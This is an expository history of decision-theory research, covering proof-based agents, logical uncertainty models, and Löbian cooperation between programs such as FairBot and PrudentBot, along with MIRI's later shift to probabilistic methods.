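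In March 2012 Slepnev analyzed the limited predictor problem, which is essentially Wei Dai's first Newcomb variant. The predictor runs the agent for N steps and assumes two-boxing if it has not finished. An agent with a halting oracle succeeds if N is reasonably large, because the oracle does the long searches instantly. Slepnev found, unexpectedly, that an ordinary program can fail even when N is large. If N is a large random number, writing it down means listing its digits, which takes about log N bits. Any proof about the world must quote the world program, including N, so it is longer than log N bits. There are about N strings of that length, so an agent that tries them all in order needs more than N steps to reach the proof, and by then the predictor has already assumed two-boxing.

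The agent can succeed if N is huge but has a short definition, like 3^^^3. Slepnev designed an agent that knows a bound on its own running time and looks for proofs of what follows from returning a given action within that time. The bound grows doubly exponentially with the length L of the proof the agent needs, so the agent is fast enough if N is larger still. Slepnev concluded more broadly that a program can control other things besides its output, such as how long it runs or how much memory it uses, if it can prove that they affect its utility.

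This did not solve ASP, where the predictor searches for proofs instead of simulating the agent. Earlier that month Nesov had tried to extend his chicken rule to ASP. His agent takes both boxes if it proves, in an early part of its search, that the predictor expects one-boxing. If the predictor expects one-boxing only when it finds a proof, and the proof system is sound, the rule never triggers, so the agent cannot learn the prediction during that part of the search. A commenter said that neither they nor Slepnev understood Nesov's explanation, and objected that an agent checking every proof must eventually find the one that traces the predictor's run. Nesov replied that his agent would stop long before that, as soon as it had proved how the prediction depends on its choice.

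### When there is no proof

An agent can also fail because it finds too few proofs, as the halting-oracle agent does when an action has no provable utility. Fallenstein encountered this problem in 2012 while trying to model an AI that rewrites its own code. Such an AI has to choose between options whose consequences it cannot fully prove, so it needs probabilities for logical statements.

Fallenstein's model, posted in August 2012, defines these probabilities exactly. A "logical world" labels every sentence of arithmetic shorter than 3^^^3 symbols true or false, in any combination. The model lists the first 4^^^^4 theorems of PA, a vastly larger number, and discards every world that one of these theorems shows to be contradictory. The remaining worlds get equal weight, and a sentence's probability is the share of them that label it true.

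For example, with only two sentences, P and Q, there are four worlds. If the only theorem is "P implies Q", it eliminates the world in which P is true and Q is false. Three worlds remain, so P has probability 1/3 and Q has 2/3. Q is true in the one remaining world where P is true.

The agent is given the possible world programs with their weights, and then proceeds as follows:

1. If some policy has probability 0 of being the one it follows, follow that policy.
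2. For every policy, calculate the expected utility in the logical worlds where the agent follows it.
3. Follow the policy with the highest expected utility.

Step 1 is the chicken rule again, and it prevents step 2 from dividing by zero. The agent never acts on this rule. Since PA is sound, the list of theorems cannot eliminate the world in which every sentence has its actual truth value, and that world includes whatever the agent actually does. The agent does no open-ended search, so it always finishes, although no physical computer could run it.

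Fallenstein chose the definition's equal weights "for lack of a better idea". A reader suspected a bias, since a long "or" statement is easier to satisfy than a short one and perhaps deserves a higher probability. Slepnev asked whether the probabilities would converge as the limits grew. They do if only the number of theorems grows, but eventually PA traces the agent's run and every policy except the actual one gets probability 0. Nobody knew what happens if the limit on sentence length then grows too.

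Another reader complained that the model obscured the hard problem of reconciling quick estimates with the certainties that longer proofs provide. Fallenstein answered that the model was only meant to say what maximizing expected utility under logical uncertainty could mean. The model achieves that narrower aim because it is exact enough to prove theorems about, but it gives little reason to trust the numbers.

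### Logical priors

A year later Slepnev described a different approach in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013). He credited most of the ideas to himself and Paul Christiano, another participant, and earlier ideas to Wei Dai. The notes begin with a version of counterfactual mugging in which a digit of pi replaces the coin. An agent that cannot calculate the digit should agree to pay, because as far as it knows either outcome is possible. An agent that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. But if the weaker agent had to write the stronger one, it would write one that pays.

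Slepnev concluded that the stronger agent should act on a "logical prior" inherited from its creators, who did not know the digit. It should still calculate the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet. The participants therefore needed a way to assign weights to theories that may be inconsistent, such as PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is even".

They first tried to build such theories at random, adding one axiom at a time and checking only for short proofs of a contradiction. This process can get stuck because a statement and its negation may both produce a short contradiction. They then scored each theory by how many consistency checks it passes, and defined A as implying B if adding B to A does not lower the best available score. By this definition, PA implies both that PA is consistent and that it is not, since either addition gives a consistent theory.

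The third attempt worked better. The agent picks valid proofs at random, with a probability that depends on their length, and keeps those that show "if the agent returns a, the utility is u" for some u. The probability of u given action a is its share of the proofs kept for that action. This works in inconsistent theories too, because the agent can estimate the shares from a finite sample. The agent then averages over the theories it cares about.

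On its own, this agent would take an ordinary bet on the digit without calculating it. Slepnev therefore borrowed from UDT2 and let the agent choose which program to run. A program that calculates the digit and bets accordingly wins in both theories, so the agent prefers it to guessing. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent runs a program that pays. Slepnev called the result "UDT1.5" because he didn't want to use up a full version number on something that might be wrong.

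The method still needs a suitable weighting of theories, and nobody had said how to choose one. It also relies on proof length to keep spurious proofs from dominating. Slepnev had objected to tests based on proof length in 2011, but he did not address that objection in the notes.

### Fair problems and unequal games

When Slepnev and Nesov discussed a joint paper under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev proposed organizing it around the distinction between "fair" and "unfair" problems. He called a problem fair if there are easy proofs of what utility each action leads to. Newcomb's Problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents are both fair in this sense. He thought the group had a good enough account of fair problems but no account of "even slightly" unfair ones, such as ASP and the Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs.

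Suppose mutual cooperation gives one player a utility of 2 and the other 2.1. Even this small difference means that the players look for proofs about different utilities, so they no longer run the same computation, and neither can conclude from the code alone that their choices will match. In bargaining, the players must also choose between several good outcomes. In the game with numbers up to 10, a 5–5 split and a 9–1 split both use up the whole sum, and a search for proofs does not favor either.

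Nesov hoped for something more general, in which an agent would be specified by a proposition about its actions instead of by an algorithm. He did not know how other agents could reason about an agent defined this way. Slepnev found the idea very speculative.

In the 2019 discussion of ASP, Slepnev listed three classes of fair problems he had since defined: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. They are basically equivalent, and ASP does not translate into any of them. He had not managed to define a fair class for programs without oracles.

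## From cooperating programs to MIRI's agent foundations

Two copies of one program can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because their choices must match. In 2010 Slepnev found a way for two different programs to cooperate and posed it as a puzzle in *AI cooperation in practice*. Programs A and B can each read both source codes. A searches all proofs up to some huge length. If it finds a proof that A and B return the same value, it returns 1 (cooperate); otherwise it returns 0 (defect). B works the same way, but may use a different proof system and length limit.

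Both programs cooperate, although it may seem that each would wait for the other until both searches ran out. Let S be the statement "A and B return the same value". If S has a proof, both programs find it and return 1, so S is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if S is provable, then S". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S, and both programs find the proof.

Because the proof searches are limited, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Slepnev sketched one but warned that he had studied the subject for only four days. He guessed that the proof would be about 10,000 bits long, so the search would have to try about 2^10,000 candidates. A reader estimated that a computer the size of the universe could search proofs of up to about 500 bits.

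Another reader thought the strategy failed against a "Defection Rock", an opponent that always returns 0, because if A also defects, the values match and A should then cooperate. But A cooperates only if it finds a proof that the values match, and a true statement may have no proof within its reach. If A returned 1, it would have found a proof that its value equals the Rock's, which would be false. A sound system has no such proof, so A defects. A cannot use this argument itself, because it would have to assume that its own proof system is sound.

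A does less well against an opponent that always cooperates. In that case, A looks for a proof that it will itself return 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. By Löb's theorem, it finds such a proof, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3.

### Program equilibrium

In 2012 Slepnev discovered by accident that academics were already studying games between programs that read each other's code. He and Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician, had searched the literature earlier with the wrong keywords. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz had introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

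The standard example, which economists had found in the 1980s, is a program that cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If one player submits it, the other can do no better than to submit it too. But an extra space in one copy makes both defect.

Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program equilibrium at Carnegie Mellon University, said in a February 2026 podcast interview with Daniel Filan (*Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*) that such programs can stabilize any outcome that gives both players at least as much as mutual defection. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, they get 1.2 and 2.4 on average, respectively, and each submits a program that defects if the other departs from the arrangement. Reading source code therefore makes cooperation possible,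 but the players still have to settle on one of many equilibria, as in the bargaining games that the list had failed to solve.

As far as Slepnev could tell, nobody in academia had found Löbian cooperation, which does not require the programs to be alike.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

MIRI held a workshop in Berkeley in April 2013 at which six people turned Slepnev's idea into a general theory. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, begin with an agent called FairBot:

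**FairBot** cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise it defects.

If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. Let P be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and Q be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The proof takes three steps:

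1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □P → Q and □Q → P.
2. A proof of "P and Q" contains a proof of each, so PA proves □(P and Q) → (P and Q).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "P and Q".

The proof doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. As Oesterheld told Filan, if two programs each defect when they find a proof that the other defects, both will defect by the same argument. The designer has to choose which action each program tries to prove the other will take.

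A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium, because a player facing FairBot gets 2 by provably cooperating and at most 1 by defecting. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives this result again for AI agents that condition their behavior on each other's code.

FairBot shares the 2010 program's weakness, since it cooperates with CooperateBot, an agent that always cooperates. The workshop group designed PrudentBot to correct this. It runs a second test that involves DefectBot, an agent that always defects:

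**PrudentBot** cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot. Otherwise it defects.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. The table gives the payoff to the agent named at the left of each row.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
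|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot by arguing that people do this all the time without qualms. Someone with a cold could stay at home or go out and infect others. The virus could in theory mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, and nobody feels obliged to cooperate by spreading the cold. The example works because nobody cares about the virus. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the June 2013 post that announced the paper, LaVictoire points out that if a player cares about its opponent's welfare, the payoffs change and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

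### Calculating what the agents do

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. A modal agent's choice depends only on what is provable about how its opponent acts toward it and toward certain simpler agents. Provability logic, the branch of logic that studies the symbol □, can be used to work out the outcome of a match between two such agents without searching for proofs. Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that does this, and LaVictoire wrote that the group found nothing as good as PrudentBot until they had the program.

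The calculation runs through stages 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each stage, a statement counts as provable in PA if it was true at every earlier stage. No stage comes before 0, so at stage 0 everything counts as provable, even a contradiction. After some stage the truth values stop changing, and the final values show what the agents do.

When FairBot plays against itself, it cooperates at stage 0 because everything counts as provable there. It also cooperates at every later stage, because it has cooperated at all the earlier ones. Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at stage 0 for the same reason as before, but it defects from stage 1 onward because DefectBot defects at every stage.

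The same method shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. A weaker version that used PA for both tests would, like FairBot, cooperate with DefectBot at stage 0 and defect from then on. To cooperate with its own copy, it would need "my opponent defects against DefectBot" to be true at every earlier stage, but this is false at stage 0. The weaker version therefore defects against itself, and against FairBot for the same reason. PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent, which rules out stage 0. The statement is true from stage 1 onward, so PrudentBot passes its own test.

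An agent that checks only how its opponent will treat it also cannot match PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot. If such an agent provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return. PA then proves that both FairBot and CooperateBot cooperate with the agent, so the agent treats them alike and cooperates with CooperateBot as well. PrudentBot can tell them apart only because it also checks how they treat DefectBot.

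PrudentBot is not the best possible agent, and Barasz and colleagues found it hard to define "best". Their TrollBot cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against agents that sensibly defect against DefectBot. JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. A player could exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot and defecting against JustBot, but no modal agent can do this because FairBot and JustBot always act alike. Slower versions of FairBot act only on proofs in stronger systems, and any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with the slowest of them.

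### From the list to MIRI

The paper's six authors were Barasz, Herreshoff, LaVictoire, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein, who came from the mailing list. They credited Slepnev with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself, reproduced it from an unpublished draft, and thanked Wei Dai, Drescher, Nesov and Slepnev for comments. In the announcement, LaVictoire traced FairBot to Slepnev's 2010 post and listed about a dozen other LessWrong posts as further reading, including Slepnev's and Nesov's work on the chicken rule and spurious proofs.

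Slepnev applied Löb's theorem to cooperation in 2010, three years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's main paper on self-trust. Filan was therefore probably wrong to suggest to Oesterheld that researchers had thought of using the theorem because it was already an obstacle to building agents that trust themselves.

Slepnev was a research associate of the Singularity Institute only briefly. In the discussion of Richard Ngo's *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective on AI alignment, a former associate, evidently Slepnev, recalled that he had joined hoping to do decision theory and found less of the mathematics he liked than he had expected. He also recalled being overwhelmed by the many emails about saving the world, on top of his job at Google. Fallenstein became more involved. The 2014 workshop version of *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein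 and colleagues, lists MIRI as Fallenstein's employer.

Slepnev continued to contribute from outside. In 2014 and 2015 he and Fallenstein restated the halting-oracle agent in provability logic, and *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the translation with a small example. The world returns 10 if the agent takes action 1, and 5 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if I take action 1, the world returns 10". Let p be "the agent takes action 1" and q be "the world returns 10". The two programs then become two formulas:

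- q ↔ p
- p ↔ □(p → q)

Since q is equivalent to p, the second formula becomes p ↔ □(p → p). The statement p → p is trivially provable, so p is true, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

In general, the agent takes the action with the best provable outcome, as in the earlier versions. If there are finitely many actions and outcomes, and the world is itself a formula of this kind, an ordinary computer can calculate the choice, so the oracle is no longer necessary. The method covers only worlds simple enough to translate into such formulas.

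### Reasoning about impossible actions

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presented proof-based UDT to academic AI researchers. A "counterpossible" supposes something logically impossible, such as a fixed program returning a value it does not return. Soares and Fallenstein found no existing theory of counterpossibles that a decision procedure could use.

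Their version of the agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. This order makes the chicken rule unnecessary. If PA proved that the agent will not take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then either take that action, which is impossible if PA is sound, or take another action that provably leads to the best outcome, and get that outcome.

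The safeguard works only when the agent is reasoning about itself. Suppose the actions High, Medium and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and someone uses the procedure to find the best action for a program that always plays Low. PA proves that this program does not play Medium, and therefore that playing Medium would lead to outcome 3. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it recommends Medium. This made Soares and Fallenstein doubt whether logical implication was the right way to define "what would happen if".

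They also examined a graph of causes and effects in which one node stands for the agent's algorithm. Changing that node changes every copy of the agent at once. But someone has to recognize the copies, even when they are written in another language or deliberately obscured. Nobody knew, either, how a change to one algorithm should affect others that merely resemble it. Both approaches also had trouble handling chance. Soares and Fallenstein thought progress might come from a theory of logical uncertainty, the subject of Fallenstein's 2012 model and Slepnev's logical priors.

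### From proofs to probabilities

Around 2016, MIRI's researchers largely switched from proofs to probabilities. They worked with logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. They also worked with reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle.

One reason was the problem of self-trust. An agent may want to build a successor that takes only actions the successor has proved safe. If both use the same formal system, Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving in general that the successor's proofs are reliable. The theorem does not apply in the same way to probabilities, so the new methods partly removed this obstacle.

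They also removed the mechanism that had made FairBot cooperate. An obvious replacement for FairBot cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from its opponent. Two such agents push each other to full cooperation, but neither is playing a best response, and the approach had no obvious equivalent of PrudentBot.

A MIRI proposal was meant to recover both agents by giving each player an accurate prediction as a string of letters. The first letter is what the opponent will do, the next is what the opponent predicts the player will do, and so on. The new FairBot copies the first letter, or cooperates if the string is empty. A critic objected that real agents would have to work out these predictions themselves and prove that their opponent followed the same scheme. Two agents proving this about each other would need Löb's theorem again, and could then use it directly to cooperate.

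Barasz and colleagues had reasoned about unlimited proof searches and remarked that logicians knew versions of Löb's theorem for limited ones. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch of MIRI proved the version needed to show cooperation. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Roughly, if a proof system proves that, for every k, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most k symbols, then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Taking p(k) to be "FairBot with search limit k cooperates with itself" shows that a FairBot with a large enough limit cooperates with itself. The result extends to different agents with different limits, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof and searches further when its opponent's code is longer. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBot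 does against itself, and all of them at first gave the wrong answer.

Oesterheld avoided proofs. His agent cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. Two such agents don't simulate each other forever because each level of simulation has a small chance of stopping and cooperating. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this agent and a proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other.

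In the 2026 interview, Oesterheld gave a practical reason to care about such agents. A charity that let an AI system manage its donations might publish the system's source code so that other charities' systems could check how it would respond to them. He said he liked the proof-based work but doubted that anyone could prove much about realistic programs. Filan took the proofs to stand for well-founded beliefs and hoped that something like Löb's theorem would hold for those too. MIRI's experience with probabilities suggests that the theorem does not carry over automatically.

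### Trust and the value of the research

Research on Wei Dai's theory has continued. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when a UDT agent that uses probabilities would choose not to modify its own decision procedure. The analysis is limited to fair problems, in which an agent's payoff depends only on how it ends up behaving. UDT1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, and any policy that involves self-modification has an equivalent that produces the same behavior without it. Since the two policies are equally good, a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

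Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying. A real agent cannot plan its response to every possible observation in advance, so it has to trust later decisions that it cannot yet predict. The original UDT is more realistic because it chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues proved a similar result for it by assuming that such failures do not occur, and conceded that the result depended mostly on this assumption.

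In August 2026, Wei Dai and Ngo debated whether this work had been a sensible route to safe AI, in the discussion of *What just happened?*. Wei Dai objected that Ngo had been too lenient toward MIRI, which had planned to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Ngo replied that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully" because its first step was to solve agent foundations. Failure at that step would do little harm, while success would help the researchers understand agency well enough to choose their next step better. Ngo also asked for evidence that MIRI still held to the plan in 2016. Wei Dai's evidence was MIRI's published plans from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and a former employee's later account that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push toward general AI. This evidence is suggestive, but it bears more on what MIRI meant to do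 after the theory than on the theory itself.

Commenters also asked what kind of insight into agency would help alignment without making AI more capable, much as Wei Dai had asked in 2012. Ngo acknowledged a gap in the argument on this point. Others doubted that intelligence has a simple theory. Ngo answered that physics must have looked just as messy before Newton.

Slepnev, identifiable as the person the cooperation paper credits with its main result, made a more modest claim. He saw little connection between agent foundations and aligning the AI systems that companies are now building. He considered it "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, and left others to decide whether it deserved money or prestige.
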